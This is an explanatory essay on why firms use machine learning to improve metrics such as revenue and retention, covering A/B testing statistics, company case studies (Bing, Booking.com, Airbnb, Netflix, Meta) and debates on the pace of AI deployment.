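# Why companies use machine learning to improve core business metrics, and what this means for the pace of AI deployment

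## Learned systems, business metrics and the question of pace

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. A programmer who wants to filter junk mail can write the rules by hand, or can give a program thousands of messages that people have marked as junk or not and let it find the features that separate the two. A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from this kind of training instead of from handwritten rules. Companies use learned systems to choose which products a shopper sees first and which advertisement appears beside a search and, more recently, to answer customers' complaints and draft code.

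Companies use machine learning mostly to improve a core business metric, a number they use to manage their main business, such as revenue, cost per order, the share of customers who come back, or the time people spend on a site. Managers can check these numbers daily, and on a website they can compare them between two versions of the same page. This makes the benefit of a learned system unusually easy to see. It also raises the question of how soon firms start using AI once it can do a job, which applies well beyond online shopping.

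### How a prediction turns into revenue

Suppose someone searches for "kettle" in an online shop that stocks two, one at £60 and one at £35. A learned system estimates from past searches that 2 in 100 such shoppers will buy the £60 kettle if it is listed first, and that 4 in 100 will buy the £35 one if that is listed first. Multiplying price by probability gives expected sales per search of £1.20 for the £60 kettle and £1.40 for the £35 one, so the shop lists the £35 one first. Over a million searches, the 20p difference adds up to £200,000 in sales. A shop that ranks by profit would use its margin instead of the price, which could reverse the order. If it made £20 on the £60 kettle and £8 on the £35 one, the expected profits would be 40p and 32p.

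The order matters because few people look far down a page. *Predicting Clicks* (Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno, 2007), a Microsoft paper on search advertisements, cites a fall in clicks of as much as 90% between high and low positions. Relevance alone does not settle the order, since both kettles are good answers to the search. *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024), a survey, separates measures of relevance from "revenue-aware" ones, which add up the prices of what people bought from the top few places in the list.

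Expected revenue can be harder to calculate in real shops. On eBay, some goods have a fixed price and others go to auction, so the final price of an auction item is unknown when the page loads. In *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings*, Kocher and Arun (2026) estimated the extra revenue to expect from showing an auction item one more time, which let auction and fixed-price items compete for the same places. Revenue rose in live tests, and the system went into production.

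### Three kinds of metric

Companies use revenue to judge advertising, search ranking, pricing and most product recommendation. A recommender system is a learned system that chooses which items, videos or posts each user sees. Shops often judge these systems by revenue per visit. *A/B Testing Measurement Framework for Recommendation Models Based on Expected Revenue* (Hejazi nia, Hosseini and Sih, 2019) splits this metric, for the office-supplies retailer Staples, into conversion rate, the share of visits that end in a purchase, and average order value, the average revenue from each purchase. More generally, a conversion is any action the seller wants a user to take after seeing an item or an advertisement. Splitting revenue per visit is useful because the two factors can move in opposite directions. For example, a system that promotes cheap goods may increase the number of buyers but reduce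 how much each one spends.

Engagement is less directly tied to revenue. A video service wants people to watch for longer and return more often because they then see more advertisements or are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. According to *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary of the company's own paper, YouTube trained its ranking model on past clicks weighted by how long the person then watched, so that it predicted watch time rather than just clicks. Social media companies design their feeds to improve similar metrics, and a chatbot's maker can also count daily users and return visits.

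Companies use learned systems to cut costs when they have them answer routine support questions, flag suspicious card payments, adjust a building's cooling or write software. Customers may never notice the change, so the firm looks for it in its wage bill, fraud losses or electricity bill. Running the system also costs money, which can cancel the savings. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022), an account of Google's model for search advertisements, reports that many techniques from the research literature improved accuracy significantly but were not worth the extra computing.

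### Tests, proxies and guardrails

Comparing users who have a feature with users who lack it can badly mislead a company about whether a new system caused a rise in a metric. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments by practitioners from Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, gives an example from Microsoft's Office 365. Subscribers who see more error messages are less likely to cancel, because heavy users run into more errors and also value the product more. The chapter's remedy is the A/B test, which randomly gives some users a new version and others the old one, then compares a metric between the groups. Random assignment tends to put similar shares of heavy users in both groups.

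Lift is the percentage by which the metric is higher under the new version than under the old one. If 3.00% of visitors buy from the old page and 3.06% from the new one, the lift is 2%. That is a respectable result, since the chapter puts the usual improvement at between 0.1% and 2%. Much larger lifts occur, and they can come without machine learning. In 2012 an employee at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, lengthened the headlines of advertisements, and revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. An A/B test measures a change's effect regardless of its technical sophistication, so learned systems have to compete with simple changes like this one for engineers' time.

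Live tests can also contradict results from past data. *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (2016) reports a trial in Google's app store, in which engineers compared an existing model with two newer ones. On past data, the existing model scored 0.726 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the newer models scored 0.722 and 0.728. With real users, the lower-scoring new model raised app acquisitions by 2.9% over the existing model, and the other raised them by 3.9%.

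Most tests last only a week or two, but companies care about results over years. They therefore rely on proxy metrics, which can be measured quickly and stand in for long-term goals, though these can fail. At the home-rental company Airbnb, people who spent a long time on a listing's page were more likely to book it, so engineers trained a model to predict long views as well as bookings. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (Haldar, Abdool and colleagues, 2018) reports that long views then rose by a large margin but bookings did not change. The engineers suspected that some of the long views went to expensive homes, listings with hard-to-read descriptions and funny listings.

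A guardrail metric is a number that must not get worse if a change is to go live. Bing could quickly raise revenue by covering its pages with advertisements, so it also checks whether users keep coming back. Speed is another guardrail for learned systems, because large models take time to run, and a more accurate model may lose money if it keeps customers waiting. When the travel site Booking.com deliberately slowed its pages by about 30%, conversion fell by about 0.5%, according to *150 successful machine learning models*, a summary of a 2019 paper by the company's staff.

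### From click prediction to language models

Search advertising was an early home for all this. Advertisers usually pay a search engine only when someone clicks, so the income to expect from showing an advertisement is

expected revenue = probability of a click × price per click.

By 2007, according to Richardson and colleagues, most search engines ranked advertisements mainly by the advertiser's bid multiplied by the probability of a click. Yahoo, the main exception, still ranked by bids alone but planned to switch. An engine could estimate the probability for an old advertisement by dividing clicks by showings, but a new one had no history. If the true click rate is 5%, the engine must show an advertisement about 1,000 times to be 85% sure that its estimate is within one percentage point. Richardson and colleagues instead trained a model on advertisements that Microsoft had already shown.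 The model used features such as the advertisement's wording, the page it linked to and the record of advertisements for related searches, so it could estimate a click rate for an advertisement that nobody had yet seen.

Around 2004, Amazon tested ranking search results by what people who typed the same words had gone on to buy. A search for "24", the television series, used to return CDs of 24 Italian songs and clothes for 24-month-old toddlers, but with the new ranking it returned the series. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, the test increased Amazon's overall revenue by 3%, or hundreds of millions of dollars.

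The models then grew. McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, write that a typical industrial model might make predictions on billions of events a day. During the 2010s companies moved to deep neural networks, which pass data through several layers of simple computing units and need less handcrafting of the inputs. Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, credit them with dramatic improvements. Airbnb began with a scoring formula that people had written by hand. Replacing it with a learned model, built from many small decision trees, produced one of the largest jumps in bookings in the company's history, but the gains then stopped. The first neural network that Airbnb managed to launch did no better than the trees, though later versions did. Haldar and colleagues add that failed attempts outnumbered successful ones. Industrial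 papers can obscure this, since companies mostly write up what worked. By 2018 the practice was routine at some firms. Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi (2018), in *Learning to Match*, count hundreds of learned models at Booking.com, each tested in a randomized experiment.

Language models let companies use machine learning without collecting data or training a model themselves. Airbnb had to do both to build its ranking model, which did one job for one company. After 2022, firms could pay an AI developer, a company that builds and releases language models, for access to a general model that could draft text, answer customers and write code. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the developer of the Claude models, calls the speed of uptake unprecedented and attributes it to the tools' usefulness, their use of existing digital infrastructure, and an interface that people can use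 just by typing or speaking. Anthropic sells these tools, but the last two reasons are fairly obvious, and neither applied to a click-prediction model in 2007.

### Three clocks

The question "How fast is AI spreading?" can have three different answers for one technology, depending on which moment the speaker means. The capability clock marks when a system can first do a task, perhaps only in a laboratory. The deployment clock marks when a firm first puts it into live use with customers or staff. The diffusion clock marks when most firms use it. Adoption is a single firm's decision to use a technology, or the share of firms that have decided to use it. Diffusion is the spread of those decisions through an industry or economy.

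The delay between developing an AI system and deploying it varies widely by use. An engineer can change a website's recommendation algorithm and test it at once, but an aviation regulator has to approve a change to flight-control software. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI coding assistants reached widespread use among software developers one to four years after release. Medical systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years to gain approval, be integrated into clinics and have doctors trained to use them.

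Much disagreement about the pace of AI comes from confusing how quickly companies release a capability with how quickly people start using it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, insist that "deployment is not diffusion". They argue that a chatbot's maker can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but that what matters is how many use it, for how long and for what. Their example is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after release, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use then jumped when OpenAI began choosing the model automatically. The jump is a little at odds with the rest of their argument, because it means that product design, which a company can fix quickly, caused part of the delay.

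Each stage of AI development and adoption also needs its own measure. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan pairs new methods with benchmarks, products with studies of how much they help, early adoption with surveys, and the economy's wider adaptation with economic indicators. A high benchmark score measures only capability, not progress in the later stages.

### The argument for speed and the argument against

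The argument that companies will deploy AI quickly rests on measurement and competition. Once a system can do a task, a firm can test it on a fraction of its customers. If the core metric rises, the firm loses money each day it keeps the old version. Competitors can run the same test, and a firm that waits may lose business to one that does not. On this account, these pressures make firms deploy capable systems soon after those systems exist.

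*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes this reasoning further, predicting that competition will push firms to hand over decisions as well as tasks, including investment and supply chain management. It also expects companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind, possibly until they can no longer compete. This forecast is based on incentives, not on measurements of how firms have behaved. In interviews for *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025), one interviewee recalled questions like "Hey, we've seen competitor X doing this", and another complained that competition was pushing firms when they should have been looking for good uses themselves. These remarks show that rivalry can lead a firm to adopt AI without any measured gain. That would speed up adoption, but the rest of the argument assumes that firms adopt machine learning because it improves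 a metric.

Others argue that organizations change slowly whatever the technology can do. Narayanan and Kapoor hold this view even assuming that capabilities keep advancing rapidly. In their experience, the parts of a job that AI speeds up are seldom the bottlenecks, because earlier software already captured the easy gains and the remaining obstacles are legal or institutional. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) reaches a similar position from older management research, which found that most failures occur during implementation, after the decision to adopt. It argues that because nearly every firm can now buy the same leading models, differences in results must come from firms' ability to absorb them. This inference is a little hasty, since firms also differ in the work they need done,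 but it does explain why access to a model predicts so little about a firm's results.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets the slow view beside the argument that AI could spread quickly. Sufficiently capable systems might adapt themselves to each organization and remove obstacles to their own deployment, in which case the slow spread of earlier technologies would be a poor guide. The same work finds that current evidence is mixed, because uptake has been faster than for any precedent but effects on the whole economy have been hard to find. This could be because firms are integrating AI slowly, or because they are in the flat early stretch of a "productivity J-curve", in which they spend years reorganizing before output rises.

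Both camps could be right about pace, with a few firms deploying within months and most others taking a decade. They mainly disagree about how widely the conditions of an online shop apply. An A/B test works best with thousands of users to divide at random, a metric that responds within a week or two, and a change that is easy to make. A search page offers all three, but a hospital or law firm seldom does, so it may have to decide whether to deploy a capable system without the measured improvement that made the decision easy for the online shop.

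## How a measured gain becomes a decision to deploy

### The decision rule

In the simplest case, a firm deploys a learned system if

lift × yearly value of the metric > cost of building, running and maintaining the system.

Suppose two hypothetical retailers can each spend $5 million on a new ranking system that raises sales by 0.5%. The first sells $200 billion of goods a year, so it gains $1 billion in annual sales, 200 times the system's cost. The second sells $20 million a year and gains $100,000, so its added sales would take 50 years to equal the cost. Only the first retailer should deploy the system, even though both would get the same percentage gain.

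Only part of each extra sale is profit. If a retailer keeps 5 cents of each extra dollar after paying for the goods, the large firm gains $50 million a year and the small one $5,000. At that margin, a firm needs $20 billion in yearly sales to recover the $5 million within a year. A ranking system may last several years, so firms with lower sales could also recover the cost, but the small firm would not do so within any realistic estimate of the system's lifetime.

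Early deployment tends to concentrate in large firms because the gain grows in proportion to sales, while much of the cost is fixed. Engineers have to design and train a model whether it serves a thousand shoppers or a hundred million. For the largest firms, even very small lifts can be worth pursuing. *Proximity Features* (2026), from Airbnb, reports a 0.16% rise in worldwide bookings as its largest success, and another rise of 0.011%. Smaller firms often get similar systems later, by renting them from a supplier that spreads the building cost over many customers or by copying what larger rivals have tested.

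Microsoft measured how speed affected Bing's revenue to decide how many engineers should work on making it faster. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes tests in which the company deliberately delayed search results for some users. Each 100-millisecond difference changed revenue by 0.6%. Bing earned over $3 billion a year, so a 100-millisecond speedup was worth $18 million a year, enough to pay for a sizable team. If speed had the same effect at a site with $20 million in annual revenue, the gain would be $120,000 a year, which might pay for one engineer.

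The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows the lift before building the system. Microsoft spent more than $25 million on showing Facebook and Twitter content beside Bing's search results, and engagement and revenue barely changed. If only one project in ten succeeds, and most of the cost comes before the test, the one success has to cover the cost of all ten. For the hypothetical ranking system, the sales needed to break even, ignoring margins, rise from $1 billion to $10 billion. A large firm can also run many such projects at once and rely on the average return, whereas a smaller one may run out of money before its first success.

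By the time a test ends, the company has already spent the money to build the model, so it only has to compare the gain with the cost of running and maintaining the system. A company may therefore sensibly launch a model that it would never have built had it known the result.

### From random assignment to launch

Before a test starts, the team chooses the metric it will use to judge the result and the guardrail metrics that must stay within set limits. This prevents the team from searching hundreds of metrics afterwards for one that improved.

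Software then divides the users into groups. At Airbnb, according to *JourneyFormer* (2026), a fixed formula converts each guest's ID into a group assignment, so the same person gets the same model on every visit. The new version usually starts with a small share of users in case it has a serious fault. *Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, 2016), a talk by the head of Microsoft's experimentation group, describes software that checks for large movements in guardrail metrics within about 15 minutes. If the early results look acceptable, engineers raise the share. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013) explains that engineers there typically raised it to about 10% of users, and that the system automatically shut down tests that did severe damage.

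At Airbnb the test then usually runs for three weeks. Whole weeks are sensible because weekend visitors may behave differently from weekday ones.

Before reading the result, analysts check that the groups are the planned sizes. In one Microsoft test that should have split users evenly, one group had 821,588 people and the other 815,482. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500,000 tests, so something had gone wrong. Microsoft finds mismatches like this every week, and they can reverse a conclusion. When Microsoft increased the number of rotating news slides on its MSN home page from 12 to 16, the new version appeared to reduce engagement because it had increased some people's clicking so much that Microsoft's filters misclassified its heaviest users as bots and removed them. After engineers fixed the error, the new version showed clearly higher engagement than the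 old one.

Analysts then calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect. Airbnb allows a new ranking model to launch if it improves a key business metric with a p-value below 0.05 and violates no guardrail. *JourneyFormer* describes such launches as "very rare", and they typically need extensive review across the organization.

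The whole testing process took 42 days on average across 21,220 Bing experiments, according to an analysis summarized on ExP, a site that collects papers from Microsoft's experimentation group. It took longer than a single test because teams often found a problem, changed the code and ran another test for a week or two. They eventually shipped the code from 33.4% of the experiments to all users.

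A clear gain does not always lead to a prompt launch. In 2008 Microsoft tested opening Hotmail in a new browser tab when people clicked its link on MSN's home page. Among about 900,000 British users, clicks on the home page rose by 8.9%, a very large effect for a few lines of code. But few sites opened links that way at the time and the idea was controversial, so Microsoft released the change only in Britain. In June 2010 it repeated the test on 2.7 million Americans, and then launched the change worldwide.

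### How many users a test needs

A test compares two averages, and both vary by chance. Suppose each version has n users, and the metric has standard deviation σ, which measures how much individual users differ. The variance of each group's average is then σ²/n. The variance of the difference between the two averages is the sum of their variances, 2σ²/n. Its square root, σ√(2/n), is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one.

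With a threshold of 0.05, a difference counts as statistically significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A firm also wants a good chance of detecting an effect that exists. To have an 80% chance, known as 80% power, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. The smallest effect that the test can reliably detect, δ, is therefore 2.8 standard errors:

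δ = 2.8 × σ√(2/n), which rearranges to n ≈ 16σ²/δ².

*Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) recommends this formula for choosing the size of a test. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, small gains take far more users to detect. If a test needs 100,000 users per version to detect a 2% lift, detecting a 0.1% lift, which is 20 times smaller, takes 20² = 400 times as many users, or 40 million per version.

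For a yes-or-no outcome such as buying, σ² equals p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who buy. In a shop where 3% of visitors buy, the formula gives these numbers:

| Lift to detect | Conversion rate, old and new | Users needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00% and 3.30% | about 52,000 |
| 2% | 3.00% and 3.06% | about 1.3 million |
| 0.5% | 3.00% and 3.015% | about 21 million |
| 0.1% | 3.00% and 3.003% | about 520 million |

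This puts the smaller of the two invented retailers at a second disadvantage, because it may be unable to tell whether the system works, even if the system is free. If its average order is $50 and 3% of visits end in a purchase, sales of $20 million mean about 13 million visits a year. It would need about three years to detect the 0.5% lift, assuming each visit is a separate user. The larger retailer, with the same order value and conversion rate, gets enough visits in a few hours, though it would still run the test for a week or more.

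A company with a few thousand daily active users can run A/B tests, as Kohavi and Thomke write, but it can reliably detect only large effects. With 3,000 different visitors a day for two weeks, the shop in the table could reliably detect a lift of about 16% or more, and few changes come close to that. A firm with too few users may instead compare people who happened to see a feature or advertisement with people who did not, but this can greatly overstate the effect. Yahoo once estimated in this way that display advertisements raised searches for a brand by between 871% and 1,198%, whereas a controlled experiment showed an increase of 5.4%.

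Reducing the variance also helps. Kohavi gives the example of 100,000 Amazon users, of whom 2% spend an average of $30, for total revenue of $60,000. A 2% lift would add $1,200. Occasionally a single account spends about $2,500, which can hide the effect of the change when that account lands in one of the groups. Amazon discovered that these accounts belonged to libraries. Kohavi recommends capping each user's spending at the 99th percentile, which removes much of the noise but ignores part of the revenue.

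Large companies also run short of users to test on, because they want to test so many things. Spotify runs over 10,000 experiments a year, and in 2025 its teams ran 520 on the mobile home screen alone. Fifty-eight teams shared that screen, so a test that ran longer than necessary took users away from another team's test.

### Microsoft Bing

Bing had enough users to test nearly everything. By 2013 it was running more than 250 experiments on a typical day, and almost every user was in about 15 of them. With five versions in each experiment, a user could see any of 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, combinations. Tests can overlap because the software assigns people to each experiment independently, so each group in an experiment sees the other changes about equally often. Each night Microsoft checked every pair of overlapping experiments for interactions. It found between zero and two a week, usually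 caused by bugs.

Most ideas don't improve the metric they are tested on. Kohavi and Thomke report that only 10 to 20% of experiments at Bing and Google have positive results. At Microsoft as a whole, a third improve the metric, a third make no difference and a third make it worse. Bing's rate is probably lower because its engineers had already improved the search engine so much. Bing eventually shipped the code from 33.4% of its experiments, which is more than the share with positive results. The two figures may cover different periods and kinds of change, and a team can have reasons to ship code that doesn't change the metric.

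Managers are poor at predicting which ideas will succeed. At Bing, program managers gave low priority to a proposal for longer advertisement headlines, and it waited for more than six months. An engineer then noticed that it needed only a few days of work and started a test without waiting for anyone to raise its priority. Within hours, revenue was so high that it triggered an alert for results that are "too good to be true", which usually indicate a bug. Nearly all of the delay came from deciding what to test. The longer headlines raised revenue by 12%, which was worth over $100 million a year, so a six-month wait cost Microsoft about $50 million.

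Small improvements add up. Kohavi and Thomke write that Bing found dozens of revenue-related changes to make each month, which together raised revenue per search by 10 to 25% a year, equivalent to compound growth of 0.8 to 1.9% a month. They also write that these changes, along with hundreds of others that made users more satisfied, were the major reason for Bing's profitability and for the growth of its share of American desktop searches from 8% in 2009 to 23%. The explanation of market share is less well supported than the revenue figures, because Kohavi ran the experimentation group and had an interest in the conclusion, and no experiment compared Bing with a Bing that did not test.

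A subtle change to the colours of text on Bing's results page was worth more than $10 million a year. Microsoft can use the testing system that measured this gain to decide quickly whether to deploy a new ranking model, and it has kept expanding that system. The company finished about 300 experiment treatments a week in 2016, and Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues put its current total at 100,000 A/B tests a year.

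### Booking.com and the value of accuracy

The best-known evidence on whether a more accurate model makes more money comes from Booking.com. In 2019, its staff reviewed about 150 customer-facing models. Some predicted whether a traveller was bringing children or could change dates, and others chose which reviews to display. The company judged the models in A/B tests, using business metrics such as conversion, cancellations and customer service tickets. *150 successful machine learning models* reports that projects using machine learning tended to bring higher returns than other successful projects. The comparison leaves out failed projects, so it cannot show whether machine learning projects had higher expected returns at the outset.

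The staff then examined 23 cases in which they had tried to replace a successful model with a new version. For each pair, they calculated how much better the new version predicted past data and how much it changed the business metric in a live test. Data Science Central's *Surprise*, an article on the study, gives the correlation between the two as −0.1, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation and 0 means no linear relationship. With only 23 pairs, this is a rough estimate, and a modest positive relationship would also fit the data. Every comparison also began with a model that already worked, so the result is weak evidence about a firm's first machine learning system. But it is strong enough to rule out the assumption that a more accurate model will reliably earn more.

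One possible reason is that the first model had already captured most of the available value. Another is that an improved model changes less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose the old model is right 80% of the time, and the new one corrects half of its mistakes but makes new ones in 5% of cases, for an accuracy of 85%. The two models give different predictions for only 15% of users, and the rest have the same experience with either model. Mavridis and colleagues explain that Booking.com tests only the users for whom the predictions differ, since the others would add no information. In this example, that leaves 150,000 of a million visitors for the test. Successive models usually differ on even fewer users, so each improvement is harder to detect than the one before.

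Customers can also dislike an accurate prediction. PhocusWire, a travel-industry news site, quotes a former Booking.com experimenter named Wood on a model that guessed which room a business traveller would choose. The model was right 75% of the time, but when Booking.com showed people the guess, they "hated it with a passion", which took only a day to establish. In another case, a model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer was viewing. People clicked on them, presumably to compare, but the choice overwhelmed them and fewer booked.

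Sometimes a better model shows no gain in A/B tests because engineering faults keep the company from running it properly. sysdesign-wiki's *Pinterest — Bridging the Gap* (2026) summarizes an investigation at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, into an advertising model that kept improving on past data but not in A/B tests. The live system did not give the model the same features it had seen in training. The model also had two halves whose outputs were matched against each other, and the live system sometimes combined halves from different versions.

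Accuracy can be a useful guide if engineers choose the right measure. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) compared several measures on past data with the revenue that each model earned on at least 5% of live traffic. Some measures followed revenue closely, especially at the later of the two filtering stages examined. Companies need such measures because they cannot test every candidate on customers. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues) reports that Amazon can evaluate only a small number of ranking models live, so engineers use past data to choose which ones to try. The Booking.com result is a reason to use past data to eliminate bad models and to base the launch decision on the live test.

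Even so, Booking.com has kept adding models. As of 2024 it had more than 480, making 400 billion predictions a day with a delay of under 20 milliseconds, according to InfoQ's (2026) report on a talk by the company's engineer Jabez Eliezer Manuel. *Lifecycle of promotional campaigns in the online travel industry* (Herrero and Livne, 2024), a set of slides by two of his colleagues, gives a figure of about 350, so the company's counts evidently depend on what it includes. Either figure is more than double the 150 or so in the 2019 study. Fewer than a quarter of Booking.com's more than 150,000 experiments since 2005 have succeeded, according to Le Fil IA's *Conférence : les coulisses de l'évolution de l'IA chez Booking.com, sans fard* (2026), an AI-written summary of Manuel's talk.

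### Why measured gains shrink after launch

A firm that launches whatever passes its tests will usually gain less than the tests measured. One cause is stopping tests early. The 5% threshold is valid only if analysts check the result once, at a time fixed in advance. If they check every day and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, false positives become more likely. With ten evenly spaced checks, a change that does nothing has about a 19% chance of appearing significant at least once. *Proximity Features* states that all its experiments "ran for sufficient duration to reach statistical significance". Taken literally, this describes the same mistake, but it may just be loose wording for tests of a planned length.

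The simplest remedy is to fix the test's duration beforehand and wait until it ends. Microsoft makes an exception for harmful tests, which it stops early because a bug may be losing money. Stopping a bad test early doesn't inflate measured gains. Some testing software instead uses "always-valid" p-values, which apply a stricter standard so that people can check the results at any time. This method is not foolproof. In a test on SeaWorld's website, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues found that the confidence level the software reported rose and fell, although according to its documentation it should only rise. The software's final p-value was 0.08, while the ordinary calculation for a fixed duration gave 0.20.

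Choosing only the ideas that test well also inflates gains, even when every test runs for its full length. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work. With 80% power, it detects 80 of those. The other 900 do nothing, but at a 5% significance threshold, about 22 of them (2.5%) appear as significant improvements and about as many appear as significant losses. The company counts about 102 wins, of which 22% are false. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues calculate this percentage from a 10% success rate, the median among several organizations that run tests at scale.

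Tests also tend to overstate the gains from changes that do work. A small test can reach statistical significance only if the measured effect is large, so the ideas that pass are disproportionately those whose results were inflated by chance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. One published marketing experiment, based on 919 visits, reported that changing a website's buttons from square to rounded raised the click rate by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the test on three sites, each with at least 1.9 million users, and measured lifts of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. They calculate that even if the true lift were 2%, significant results from a test as small as the original would exaggerate it about 28 times on average.

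Exaggeration matters most to medium-sized firms. Suppose the $5 million ranking system with a measured lift of 0.5% has a true lift of 0.2%. The retailer with $200 billion in sales still gains $400 million, and the one with $20 million should not have bought the system in either case. But a retailer with $2 billion in sales expects to gain $10 million and gains only $4 million, which is less than the system cost.

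Companies can reduce the problem by repeating surprising tests. Microsoft reran its test of Bing's new text colours on 32 million users before accepting the result. Companies can also require a lower p-value. A threshold of 0.005 would cut the share of false wins in the example from 22% to about 3%, but keeping 80% power would take about 70% more users. Comparing a result with the usual range requires no extra users. At Airbnb, 250 tests of search ranking over a year and a half raised conversion by a total of 6%, and the average successful test added 0.3%, so anyone there who sees a lift of 10% should first look for a bug.

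Novelty can produce a real lift that does not last. Regular visitors may click on a new feature out of curiosity and ignore it a month later. A change can also look worse at first than it does later, because people who are used to the old design need time to learn the new one. Analysts can check whether the lift fades from day to day, or look only at new customers, who are equally unfamiliar with both versions. They can also keep a holdout, a small group that continues without the change after everyone else has it. Herrero and Livne describe holdouts for Booking.com's promotional campaigns. All of these methods take time or users, so a firm that wants a trustworthy estimate has to move more slowly.

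### How a standing test system shortens the path

A company running its first A/B test has to write software that assigns users to versions, records what they do and calculates the results, and then find the bugs in that software. Microsoft regularly runs A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version, to check that about 95% of them show no significant difference. These tests exposed hundreds of invalid experiments. Once such a system works, an engineer can test a new model with almost no extra work by adding it as one more version and using the existing metrics, alerts and gradual increase in traffic.

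According to Kohavi, the testing system limited how many experiments Microsoft could run until 2014, but by 2016 the limit was how quickly engineers could code new ideas. With a standing system, fewer people need to approve each test. *Democratizing online controlled experiments at Booking.com* (2017) describes more than a thousand experiments running at once, with each department designing and analysing its own tests and deciding what to launch. Staff there run experiments even on bug fixes.

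Companies sometimes launch a model just to prepare this path for later ones. Haldar and colleagues considered Airbnb's first neural network worthwhile, even though it didn't increase bookings, because it proved that the company's new software could run such a model for live customers. Under the simple decision rule, Airbnb would not have launched it, but doing so removed an obstacle for later networks.

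A testing system is a large fixed cost. Microsoft's experimentation team had more than 80 people in 2017, which a company with a few million dollars in revenue could not afford. Smaller firms can rent testing software, but they still have fewer customers to test on. Firms that already run thousands of tests can therefore evaluate the next model soonest, including a language model bought from an AI developer, as long as it does a job whose results they already measure.

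## Case studies from recommendation and advertising

### Netflix and the billion-dollar estimate

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), both Netflix executives at the time, estimated in *The Netflix Recommender System* that personalization and recommendations saved the company more than $1 billion a year. This is the most famous figure for the value of a recommender system, though it is now more than ten years old. Netflix then had over 65 million members, who paid by the month and could cancel whenever they liked, so it made nearly all its decisions about recommendations with the aim of keeping them.

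A typical Netflix member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds of browsing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles, so the company had only a screen or two to offer something appealing. Recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours that people streamed, and search accounted for the rest. Monthly churn, the share of members who leave in a given month, was in the low single digits, and Netflix executives wrote that years of work on personalization had cut it by several percentage points. When churn falls, each member pays for longer and the company spends less on replacing those who leave.

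Gomez-Uribe and Hunt did not publish the calculation, but a rough version is easy to make. With 65 million members, cutting monthly churn by two percentage points keeps 1.3 million people a month who would otherwise have left, or 15.6 million a year. For the total to reach $1 billion, each must be worth about $64. If a subscription costs $8 a month, that is eight months of fees, well below the 33 months that a member stays on average when monthly churn is 3%.

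The weak step in the estimate is attributing the fall in cancellations to recommendations. Over the same years, Netflix moved from posting DVDs to streaming and began to commission its own programmes, and either change could have kept people subscribed. No years-long experiment compared members who got recommendations with members who got none, so the billion-dollar figure is the executives' judgement, which they introduce with "we think".

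Netflix ran A/B tests of single changes for two to six months each, but effects on cancellations were hard to detect. If half the members in a test stayed subscribed, Netflix needed about 2 million people per version to measure a difference of 0.1 percentage points in retention. The company therefore used viewing time, which correlated strongly with retention, as a proxy.

A later study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025), supplies part of the missing comparison. It uses a statistical model of how Netflix members decide what to watch. In the model, a title's appeal depends on the person's tastes, what they have already watched and whether Netflix is recommending it. After estimating these effects from viewing records, the researchers could calculate what people would have watched under a different recommender system. They checked the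 model against a randomized experiment that altered some recommendations and showed how viewing shifted when a title became less prominent.

The model predicts that viewing would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended titles by overall popularity alone, and by 4% if it used matrix factorization. This method from the 2000s describes each viewer and each title by a short list of numbers and matches the two. So a fairly simple kind of personalization accounts for 8 of the 12 percentage points, and the more elaborate work since then accounts for the other 4. Booking.com found something similar when it replaced models that already worked.

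Most of the increase came from showing titles to the right people, and little came from simply displaying them. Moderately popular titles gained the most, because people find hits without recommendations and very obscure films have few potential viewers.

These are estimates of viewing, and converting them to money still requires the link between viewing and cancellations that the 2015 paper assumed. The comparison also keeps the catalogue fixed, but Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argued that niche programmes are worth buying only because of personalization, so a Netflix without it would probably have a different catalogue. Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth had been a paid contractor.

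### How Meta chooses an advertisement

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, earns about 98% of its revenue from advertising. Machine learning can raise that revenue by keeping people in the apps longer, so they see more ads, or by matching ads to people better, so each ad is worth more to the advertiser. According to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the number of ads shown rose 14% from a year earlier and the average price per ad rose 12%. Together, these increases amount to revenue growth of about 28%, close to the 27% Meta reported.

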